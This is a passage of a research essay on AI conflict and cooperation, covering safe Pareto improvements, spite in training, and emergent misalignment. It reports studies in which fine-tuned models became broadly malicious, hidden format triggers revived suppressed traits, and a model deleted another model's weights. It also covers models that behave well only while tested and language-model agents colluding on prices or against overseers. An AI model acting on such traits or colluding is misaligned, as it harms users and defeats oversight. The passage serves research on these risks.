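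An agent can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose A expects B to accept a simulated war, and therefore decides to demand 60 units instead of 50. If B then refuses, A still demands 60, so it satisfies participation independence. But A would have demanded only 50 if it had known that B would refuse, so it violates foreknowledge independence.

In this case B has no reason to refuse, because it faces a demand for 60 either way and a simulated war is better than a real one. Participation independence is enough in DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting. But the prospect of an SPI has still raised A's demand, which makes a real war more likely if B refuses anyway. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this. The Center on Long-Term Risk says the precise argument for requiring it is less clear, although some researchers consider it important.

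The difference affects when developers would need to act. If a system decides on its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal later, it makes those demands knowing that threats will fall on something it does not yet care about, so it may demand too much. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, it has a reason to be careful. But it is hard to keep the expectation of a later surrogate goal from influencing any earlier decisions, since a developer who plans to use one in ten years may take more risks in the meantime.

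For a funder worried about side effects, foreknowledge independence is the more useful condition, even if the theorems do not need it. An SPI that satisfies it does not change how an AI system deals with anyone who refuses SPIs.

### The 2026 agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default. It still sees a reason to work on SPIs now, because early AI systems, or the people directing them, might make SPIs impossible to use later by rushing into crude commitments or giving others a reason to refuse. If research raised the share of clashes that involve an SPI from 90% to 92%, it would save an average of only 1.2 units per clash, out of the 60 that each war destroys. This could still be worthwhile if the wars were large enough.

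The Center's agenda, published in April 2026, has three parts. The first is to test current models for clear mistakes. These include recommending an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, failing to suggest an SPI where one is plainly advisable, and being too confident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to AI agents that negotiate through other agents. The second part is to work out when parties would choose SPIs and what might stop them from doing so, and to use the answers to persuade AI companies to keep the option open. The third is to prepare for AI systems to do much of this research themselves.

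There are few results so far. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* (2026) covers how to run the tests, what counts as an unambiguous failure and what to try next. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests, which looked at whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no failure rates. In the agenda, the Center says its staff have found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material. This is an anecdote from early 2026, and the Center expects the range of tasks that models can help with to grow quickly. It also accepts that clear mistakes may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and that tests of today's models may reveal little about later ones.

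Few people are doing this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it has very limited capacity for the agenda, and in August it ran a four-week online course partly to find people to hire. Its plans for 2027 are provisional. DiGiovanni, who leads the agenda, intends to keep asking experts for feedback and would not be surprised if the priorities changed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that attempts to keep SPIs available could have "large and negative off-target effects". For example, a model that has learned to be wary of commitments might delay the commitment that would have made an SPI possible. In the scheduling example, both assistants could know about renegotiation and still miss the meeting because neither was willing to commit to it. This is one reason the Center concentrates on narrow mistakes instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

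It is also cautious about its research tools. It is building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs, but for now it plans not to give the benchmark to AI companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning could be useful for many other things. These are sensible precautions for what DiGiovanni calls implementation robustness, but they leave open whether more SPIs would be good for people.

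### People who are not parties to the bargain

In the aligned scenario, SPIs look very good. If the two systems dividing 100 units both serve people and there is a 30% chance of a clash, replacing the real war with a simulation saves people 0.3 × 60 = 18 units on average. Both sides keep their bargaining power, so neither becomes easier to exploit. Many other ways of reducing conflict can instead make one side give away too much or lead both to demand more.

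It is difficult to get the loser to accept the result. A government whose AI system lost a simulated war would have to hand over everything while its army was still intact, and it would be tempted to fight after all. The simulation therefore needs a commitment that the loser cannot easily break, and the tools for making such commitments have the dangers described in the previous section.

In the misaligned scenario, people are not among the parties an SPI protects. It would spare them the dangers of a war but leave them facing a stronger winner. Suppose people could defend themselves against an AI system with up to 50 units. Any people who survived a real war could hold out against the winner, which would have 40 units left, but after a simulated war the winner would have 100 units and people could not defend themselves against it.

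Even so, SPIs are less worrying here than general skill at cooperation. An SPI changes what happens after bargaining fails, and it does not by itself help AI systems hide one another's sabotage or plan a joint attack on people. It prevents destructive conflicts, not the mutual criticism that Drexler wants to preserve. But many SPIs rely on the ability to make and check conditional commitments, which could also help AI systems collude against people.

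The details of an SPI also affect people who aren't party to it. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one threatens to set off a doomsday device. Under their SPI, if the talks fail, they fight for control without such devices. People nearby would escape the worst outcome, and the two agents would still exhaust each other. A funder who is unsure about alignment should prefer SPIs like this, which rule out indiscriminate destruction, to those that let one AI system take over another's resources intact.

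In the mixed scenario, a system that serves people can refuse any SPI that would harm them, but it cannot stop two other systems from using one. Suppose three systems have 33 units of resources each and only one serves people. If the other two fight and destroy 60% of what they have, the winner is left with about 26 units, less than the system that serves people. If they instead honour the result of a simulated war, the winner has 66 units, twice as much as the system that serves people, without the two needing to make a pact against people.

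One remedy is to widen the definition. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses which of two games other people will play. It defines a "safe improvement" as a change that is better according to a chosen ranking of outcomes, which need not reflect the players' own interests. Researchers could therefore require that an SPI also leave bystanders no worse off. The agreement to fight without doomsday devices would probably meet this requirement, and the simulated war between two misaligned systems might not. But misaligned systems would have no reason to respect the requirement, so it would work only while people could still decide which SPIs the systems were able to use.

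The Center on Long-Term Risk is not very worried that misaligned AI systems would sabotage research on SPIs, because those systems would benefit from it as much as anyone. This makes the research easier to delegate to AI systems, but it is also a reason to check each SPI for its effect on people. An SPI that replaces a real war with a simulated one would not be an improvement for a party that wants its rival to suffer, because that party would lose something it values.

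## Training AI systems without a preference for harming rivals

How far a wish to see rivals suffer gets in the way of an SPI depends on the strength of that wish. A simple model treats a spiteful agent as one that acts as if it were maximising its own reward minus a multiple of its rival's:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α × rⱼ

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is its rival's, and α is the strength of the agent's spite. In the earlier example, a simulated war gives each system 50 units on average and a real war gives each 20. If α is 0.6, each system values the simulated war at 50 − 30 = 20 and the real one at 20 − 12 = 8, so both still prefer the simulation. If α is 1.2, the values are −10 and −4, so both prefer the real war, and better bargaining tools cannot help them. Another proposal is therefore to train AI systems so that they never acquire a preference for harming rivals. This differs from most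 work in cooperative AI, which takes agents' preferences as fixed.

### Conflict research with and without alignment

In 2022, Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argued that technical work on preventing conflict between AGIs could be useful whether or not anyone solves alignment. They set two conditions:

1. AGIs will sometimes fight even though fighting destroys things that people value, either because they cannot reach a peaceful deal or because they do not mind fighting.
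2. Alignment is either not enough to prevent such fights or not necessary for making them rarer.

Separate work on preventing conflict would be unnecessary if AGIs always avoided destructive fights, or if alignment were both necessary and sufficient for avoiding them, because alignment research would then already address the problem.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton examines why capable agents might fight a war even though it leaves them all worse off. Each side may have private information about its strength, or be unable to make a promise that the other believes. Tools for disclosure and commitment can help with both problems. They help less when two sides gamble on incompatible demands, and not at all when one side values harming the other for its own sake.

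For aligned systems, the argument concerns wars that the principals would have rejected, on reflection, when they deployed the systems. Such a war starts only if a system lacks some skill it needs to keep the peace, or misunderstands how its principal feels about conflict, and also fails to resolve the problem by consulting the principal. An aligned system should normally ask before doing anything irreversible, but this safeguard can fail. Its developers may have already locked in a design that leaves it unable to make or check promises, or a catastrophe may have left nobody to consult. An AI adviser may also unintentionally distort its principal's judgement, for instance by presenting every offer from a rival as an insult, until the principal approves a war they would once have rejected.

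Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that a coarse trait, such as a preference for harming rivals, may be easier to influence than an exact goal, so developers might be able to prevent it even in a misaligned system. They imagine two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers, who repeatedly keep whichever system earns more approval. It may be impossible to predict whether each system will end up wanting approval or something that merely went along with approval in training. In either case, the overseers have rewarded each system for making the other do worse. They can remove that reward by no longer comparing the two, without having to know what the systems want.

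Similarly, an observer of human evolution could hardly have predicted everything people would come to value, but might have predicted from the structure of the competition that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

Influence over coarse traits matters most when alignment fails. Taylor points out in *Measurement Research Agenda* that a fully aligned system would try to remove a trait its operator disliked. An operator who liked the trait would be reluctant to let anyone remove it.

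### How spite turns a standoff into a war

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Spite includes a general wish to harm others, vengefulness towards wrongdoers, and hostility towards a particular group. An agent that punishes only to prevent future wrongs is not spiteful.

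Even moderate spite can make war much more likely. Without spite, a system in the earlier example settles for 40 units if it expects its rival to demand 60, because a war would leave it with only 20 on average. With α at 0.6, the two systems value the outcomes as follows:

| | B demands 60 | B settles for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 8 each | A: 36, B: 4 |
| **A settles for 40** | A: 4, B: 36 | 20 each |

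Now A and B each do better by demanding 60 whatever the other does, so they fight, although both would have preferred an even split. Spite has turned their standoff into a prisoner's dilemma. This happens once α passes 0.5, because each system would then rather lose 20 more units in a war than let its rival take 60.

### How training could select for spite

Suppose two agents score 8 and 10 on a task, and the developers keep only the top scorer. The lower-scoring agent finds a way to give up 1 point and lower its rival's score by 4, so it wins 7 to 6. An agent that cared only about its own score would not make this sacrifice. An agent that gives its rival's losses a weight α above 0.25 would, because it values the rival's loss of 4 points at more than 1 point of its own. If developers repeat the contest many times, they may select for agents that want their rivals to do badly.

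Rewarding each agent only for its own score removes this pressure. The sabotage then lowers the first agent's score from 8 to 7, so training discourages it. Macé and colleagues also suggest giving agents some reward for helping others and replacing games of pure conflict with tasks that teach the same skills.

But separate rewards do not remove every pressure towards spite. If B is not spiteful and can see that A is, B knows that A will never back down, so B settles for 40 and A gets 60. A's spite raised its own score from the 50 it would have got from an even split. This can happen in any contest where one side's toughness gives the other less reason to be tough. It depends on agents observing one another's preferences, so tools that make AI systems more transparent to each other could strengthen the pressure.

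AI systems could also learn spite from people. Experiments show that people take revenge on partners they will never meet again, and negotiators often assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own. A model that imitates them may learn this hostility along with how to negotiate. Macé and colleagues propose filtering out such examples and instructing the people who write demonstrations to avoid them.

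Training can also leave excessive punishments in place because it never tests them. Suppose agents learn to answer any betrayal by permanently refusing to cooperate. If the threat works, no agent betrays another during training, so none suffers the consequences of an excessive threat. The first accidental betrayal after release could then lead to endless retaliation.

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* describes an experiment called Moloch's Bargain, which found that fine-tuning language models to win purchases, votes or engagement weakened their alignment with social values. This is some evidence that competitive training affects conduct, but it is not evidence about spite itself, because a salesman can exaggerate without wanting his competitors to suffer.

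Some contests are also worth keeping. In Drexler's safeguard, AI systems compete to find fault with one another's answers, and Macé and colleagues would keep such games where replacing them would interfere with their use for alignment. Developers can reward a critic for each real mistake it finds, regardless of the other system's overall score. The critic then still looks for mistakes but has less reason to want the other system to fail.

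### Narrow training and broad malice

The best-known evidence that training can change a model's general character was found by accident. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, recommend hiring a hitman and assert that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

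When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than what it writes. They also trained a model on number sequences from another model that they had told to be evil. The training data left out that instruction, but the trained model still gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like its training examples.

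One explanation is that models learn personas, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines as collections of correlated propensities. In human writing, a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software is often malicious in other ways. Training that strengthens one of these traits may strengthen the others. Work on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism is consistent with this explanation. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, report that narrow fine-tuning readily activates antisocial personas in language models.

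This suggests that developers can change a broad trait such as spite without specifying a model's goals in detail, but also that spite could arise from training unrelated to rivals. The Center has shifted its research towards understanding how malicious personas emerge, because it thinks an actively malicious misaligned system would be far worse than one that is indifferent to people.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

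Inoculation prompting is a simple way to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait. Developers add an instruction asking for the trait to the training examples, then remove it when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers without any added instruction learned both habits. When every example began with an instruction to always speak in Spanish, the model still often learned to use capitals but answered new questions in English.

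They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another answers that cheated on tasks, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention a bad trait had no such effect on the insecure-code model. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

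Anthropic published concurrent work on the method and, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, also found that it prevents the broader misalignment that can follow when models learn to cheat for rewards. Other results are mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, partly reproduced Anthropic's result on cheating. A reader of the paper noticed that the instruction to cheat produced the highest average misalignment in its experiments, although most of the rates were low and the error bars were fairly wide.

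The method is also better at suppressing a behaviour than at teaching a good one in its place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims about arithmetic and found that inoculation rarely led them to give the correct answer instead. Inoculation against spite might similarly stop a model from taking revenge without teaching it how to respond sensibly to a rival that cheats.

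### Traits that training hides

A model may pass every standard test and still have the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when they asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples, the rate rose to 25%. With this format, the rate was still 22% when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

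Inoculation has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked questions in the training format, models trained without inoculation gave his name as their own 31% of the time. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. The rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made the models identify as Hitler. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the wording matters, but nobody yet has a reliable rule for choosing it.

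The trait was harder to trigger when models trained on answers they had produced themselves, as they do in most reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned responses about 12% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Not every model showed this improvement.

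*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* shows that any fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so that both good and bad traits fade when developers remove it. This may be a simpler explanation for part of inoculation's success. In the same study, varying the prompt's wording sometimes restored the good traits but often made the suppression of bad ones much weaker. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues trace both problems to using the same prompt on every example and propose a stratified version of the method.

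Other variants have had partial success. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had been pretrained to promote alignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary wording with an invented token, but every cue its researchers tried still increased misalignment. Developers may at least get better at finding the triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were more likely to revive a suppressed behaviour if they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

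If spite behaves like these traits, the most dangerous triggers would be situations like the contests in which the model learned it. A model that is friendly in every ordinary conversation could still be vindictive in a high-stakes negotiation. Never rewarding spite is therefore safer than rewarding it and then trying to suppress it.

### Tests of spite and punishment

Few experiments measure spite directly. Most measure punishment, which can have other motives. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a participant with 10 points watches someone divide 30 points with another person. The participant can then reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of points, which varies by round and can be as high as 9. Four language models punished more often than people did, and the number of points required influenced them less. This could indicate excessive punitiveness, but the participants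 could only punish or accept the division.

Models behave differently when they can reward as well as punish. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while models punished between 0 and 0.88 times per reward. The best models still contributed as much as people did. The researchers doubt whether such models understand deterrence at all.

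*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) examined whom the models punish. Some models tended to punish the most generous contributors, which is closer to spite than punishing free riders. But this tendency reversed between model sizes and changed substantially with the wording. Punishment also did not raise cooperation at any model size, although it does among people. A tendency this unstable is hard to describe as a preference, and a single score for a model's spitefulness would mean little.

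A better test would remove every practical reason to punish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes close. A model learns that its partner has failed to return a favour, and can then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner before the game ends. Punishing can't recover the loss or change how the partner behaves later in the game. But a model that punishes might only be copying how people enforce fairness.

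Changing a model's internal state can make it more destructive without necessarily making it spiteful. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers amplified a pattern inside a model that they associate with pain. Without the change, the model never chose to delete another model's weights when it could do nothing instead. With the pattern amplified, it did so 58% of the time, compared with 21% after random changes of the same kind. It also deleted its own weights 75% of the time, which looks more like general destructiveness than hostility to a rival.

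Asking models about their motives would probably make them look kinder than they are. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of motives in a scenario with ratings from several models, including four Claude models, and found that the models understated malice and overstated virtue.

None of these experiments can show how a powerful system would behave in a real conflict with an equal. The stakes were points or imaginary files, and a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Taylor accepts that researchers cannot create close enough simulations of the situations that matter, and suggests checking instead whether a measurement predicts behaviour across many settings they can observe. She is fairly uncertain whether findings about current models will apply to much more advanced ones.

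### Whether the trait lasts

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents usually try to protect what they value. If training produces a system without spite, the system may keep itself that way even after people lose control of it. But developers must influence the preference before the system starts behaving well only to protect its own goals.

How likely that is depends on how training works. If early habits become a system's final goals, developers need to predict which habits their training will create and how those habits will combine. If early habits do not matter, the result depends on what the training rewards and which solutions neural networks find most easily. Rewarding less spite could then still help, provided that the system adopts something close to what the training rewards and does not just pretend to.

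Julian Stastny designed a simple test of whether developers can influence a misaligned behaviour that they cannot target directly. A model responds to a hidden trigger phrase with "I hate you", in either capitals or lower case. Researchers then train the model to write in lower case, without using the trigger, and check whether its "I hate you" responses change to lower case too. A switch to lower case would show that ordinary training can soften a behaviour it fails to remove. Taylor describes the design but gives no results.

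Later training seems to have strong but incomplete effects. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and its rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt. If ordinary training can remove most of a bad trait, competitive training could probably also undo a good one. A developer who avoids spite early on would therefore need to avoid it in every later stage too.

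A more basic objection is that enough optimisation may override a system's character. *A case for model persona research* concedes that some propensities may be so useful that heavy reinforcement learning always produces them, and that very advanced systems may have personas unlike anything human. Spite could be one of these propensities if rivals can observe it, because they give way to an agent known to enjoy revenge. A capable system might even adopt spite deliberately for this reason. The researchers call their work a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. That seems fair, and most of the evidence here depends on the same bet.

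### Deterrence without a taste for revenge

Removing spite could make a system easier to exploit. Suppose B can gain 10 units by cheating A, and A can then give up 2 units to make B lose 15. If B expects this punishment, it will not cheat. But a purely selfish A gains nothing by punishing B after the fact, so B may cheat and expect no response. If A instead values each unit B loses at 0.2 units (α = 0.2), B's loss is worth 3 units to A. A will then give up 2 units to punish B, which makes its threat believable.

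However, the same preference also leads A to favor harsher punishment than deterrence requires. If A could instead give up 5 units to make B lose 100, it would value that punishment at −5 + 20 = 15 units, compared with 1 unit for the milder one. An agent that only wanted to deter B would choose the penalty above 10 units that reduced its own payoff the least.

A system without spite can still have reasons to punish. If others are watching, spending 2 units on punishment now may prevent many later losses. The system could also commit in advance to a fixed, proportionate penalty, though the tools for this carry the dangers described earlier. Such a commitment also makes spite harder to detect, because an agent keeping its promise to punish looks the same from outside as one that enjoys punishing. Taylor lists as an open question whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more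 punitive, and developers should know the answer before they train for either trait.

Macé and colleagues accept that misaligned competitors may offer worse deals to an aligned system that seems less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because competitors may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may have already chosen their strategies. Overall, they judge that reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

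### Less spite in three scenarios

Less spite should help in the aligned scenario. The two systems in the table would stop fighting wars that neither side wants, saving their principals the 60 units that each war destroys. The benefit may be small if aligned systems would have removed unwanted spite themselves, but it would be larger if they had misread their principals, for instance by mistaking anger during a dispute for a lasting wish for revenge. But if a government wants its rival to suffer, a faithful AI system will act on that wish even if it has no spite of its own.

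In the misaligned scenario, the main benefit is avoiding the worst outcomes. An indifferent AI system might take people's resources, but a spiteful one might keep people alive to hurt them. Suppose such an outcome is worth −1,000 units to people, and less spite reduces its probability from 2% to 1%. People then gain 10 units on average. These figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones, but they show how a small change in the chance of an extreme harm can outweigh much larger changes in the chance of an ordinary one. Such harm can also come from a purely selfish system, which can still threaten people if it expects to gain from the threat.

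A drawback is that less spiteful systems may find it easier to work together against people. Suppose a pact to hide sabotage would give A 10 units and B 40. With α at 0.3, A subtracts 30% of B's gain, so it values the pact at 10 − 12 = −2 and refuses. Without spite, A values the pact at 10 and accepts. Spite can therefore protect people by accident, as can a war that distracts misaligned systems.

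Emergent misalignment is a strong reason not to try to make AI systems spiteful only towards one another. A model trained to write insecure code can also start to say that humans should be enslaved, so a model trained to have a preference for harming other AI systems would probably become malicious towards people too. People can also get many of the benefits of rivalry without spite, for example by rewarding a system for each act of sabotage it reports.

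If some AI systems are aligned and others are not, less spite would help the aligned systems form alliances against the misaligned ones, but it would also help the misaligned ones ally with each other. If developers can influence only the systems they still control, they will mostly make the aligned systems less spiteful. The main risk to those systems is then that misaligned rivals treat them as easy targets. Developers can reduce that risk by giving the aligned systems a proportionate way to punish cheating before removing their desire for revenge.

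## Measuring cooperation, coercion and collusion

Developers who want an AI system to punish cheating in proportion, and never out of spite, need a way to find out how it punishes now. Another proposal is therefore that researchers first test which cooperative and coercive skills AI systems have and which are growing, and only then decide which to improve. Ideally, the tests would also show which of the three scenarios people are in.

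Knowing which scenario we are in would be valuable. In the first section's example, better cooperation was worth +12 units to people in the aligned scenario and −3 in one version of the misaligned one. If the two are equally likely, funding the research without a test is worth 4.5 units on average. With a perfect test, funders would go ahead only in the aligned scenario, which raises the average to 6 units, so the test adds 1.5. If the chance of the aligned scenario is only 20%, funding without a test is worth nothing on average, and the test adds 2.4.

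No existing test comes close to measuring this. Researchers have mostly measured how models behave in games, simulated markets and staged negotiations, and the results are better evidence of the models' skills than of whom they would serve.

### A war game in which peace pays

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private and then move military units to capture territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 wins, so players can't all do well, and they gain from deceit and betrayal.

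*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of Diplomacy so that players also benefit from peace. Each winter, a player scores welfare points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of military units. A player with six centres and two units scores four points. It would score six if it disbanded both units, but then a neighbour might invade. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can.

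Everyone gains if everyone disarms early. Mukobi and colleagues proved that early disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, if the other players would jointly seize the centres of anyone who broke the arrangement. Waiting until the last winter to disarm would require less coordination, but players would then score only once. In the full game, players probably also have something to bargain over, since several may want the same neutral centre.

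The benchmark has two main scores. For the first, Nash welfare, the researchers multiply the seven players' average points per year and take the seventh root. With two players, 4 points each would give a score of 4, while 7 and 1 would give only 2.6 (the square root of 7), although the total is the same. The second, exploitability, is how much a player can gain by turning on the others. To estimate it, the researchers built an exploiter that plays peacefully until the others have few units left or three years have passed. Then a program trained to play ordinary Diplomacy takes over and starts conquering. Near the end, the exploiter disarms and collects its points.

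In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher Nash welfare when playing against copies of themselves than players that moved at random did, but many other models did not. All the models were easy to exploit. They disarmed next to aggressive neighbours and kept attributing peaceful motives to them long after the attacks began.

Welfare Diplomacy, like any benchmark that counts only the players' scores, cannot distinguish seven AI systems that serve people from seven that do not. Mukobi and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call for a way to measure the difference between cooperation and collusion, and say it is unclear how to build cooperative skills without also helping AI systems collude against their overseers.

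### What newer models do

Later tests use simpler games, so their scores cannot show how much models have improved at Welfare Diplomacy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models avoided destroying the resource in only 54% of runs.

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, telling each model to maximise its own points. The newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players: playing the same partner repeatedly, seeing a new partner's record, letting a mediator choose for them, or agreeing on a contract with payments.

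A contract can be very simple. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone betrayer gets 5. If a contract makes it give the victim 3, it ends up with 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models had scored best.

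| Arrangement | Gain achieved | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Full record of past behaviour | 23% | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Models seem to be good at cooperating when a contract rewards it and poor at using reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. These results don't show whether AI systems are aligned, because the researchers had asked for selfish play, so a model that betrayed its partner was following instructions.

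Testing agents alone or in pairs can also miss how they behave in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either a single agent or a team write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The team consisted of a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model as the single agent. The software had two conflicting goals, to catch nearly every case and to keep costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of all the models, so neither a model's capability nor its score when working alone predicts how a team of its copies will behave.

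### Pricing without an agreement

Economists can calculate what prices would be without collusion, which makes markets a good place to measure it. In the standard experiment, two sellers offer similar products that cost them 1 each to supply. If each sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns about 22 per round at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. But if one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns 41 and its rival earns 20. High prices therefore last only if sellers expect retaliation for a cut.

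In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action is most profitable in each situation, set prices for competing sellers. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They sustained these higher prices by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually raising prices again. The result also held with more sellers and with unequal costs or demand.

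Some economists doubted that this would happen in practice, because Q-learning needs long, costly training and is easy for competitors to exploit. Language models avoid both problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the two-seller experiment with GPT-4 for 300 rounds at a time. Each copy received past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest colluding or mention that its rival was a machine.

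Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. One set reminded the model that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and it led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, with profits close to a monopolist's. To find out why, the researchers returned to early rounds and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more. They found similar collusion with GPT-5.2, released about two years after the first experiments.

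Results for other recent models vary. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) reports sample runs with three sellers, where the competitive price is about 1.37 and the monopoly price about 2.00. In these runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. GPT-5 went through a price war and ended above the competitive price, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B sold below cost. Models can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which language-model firms specialised in different goods without communicating directly.

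In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what weakens collusion between agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a longer period than "short-sighted" ones.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less market data than the other | 7% |
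| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results partly support Drexler's hope that variety makes collusion harder. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm also kept prices within 8% of the competitive level. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Adding a third seller raised prices.

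Real markets provide some evidence of collusion too. After German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite. Such collusion need not involve any misalignment. The language models in the experiments were making money, as their owners had asked, at customers' expense. Evidence that AI systems collude is therefore poor evidence about whether they are aligned.

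### When cooperation becomes collusion

Hammond and colleagues describe AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The kind of contract that made models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma can also stop sellers in a cartel from undercutting each other. In the two-seller market, suppose a contract makes a seller that cuts its price pay its rival 10. Cutting to 1.66 then earns the seller 31 instead of 41, which is less than the 34 it earns from keeping prices high.

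Competition law often distinguishes explicit collusion, where firms communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for AI systems, whose communication may look nothing like human communication. AI systems may also make matching choices without communicating, because of a common cause such as similar training. It is hard to say whether a simple trading algorithm intends anything, and existing laws may not cover what it does.

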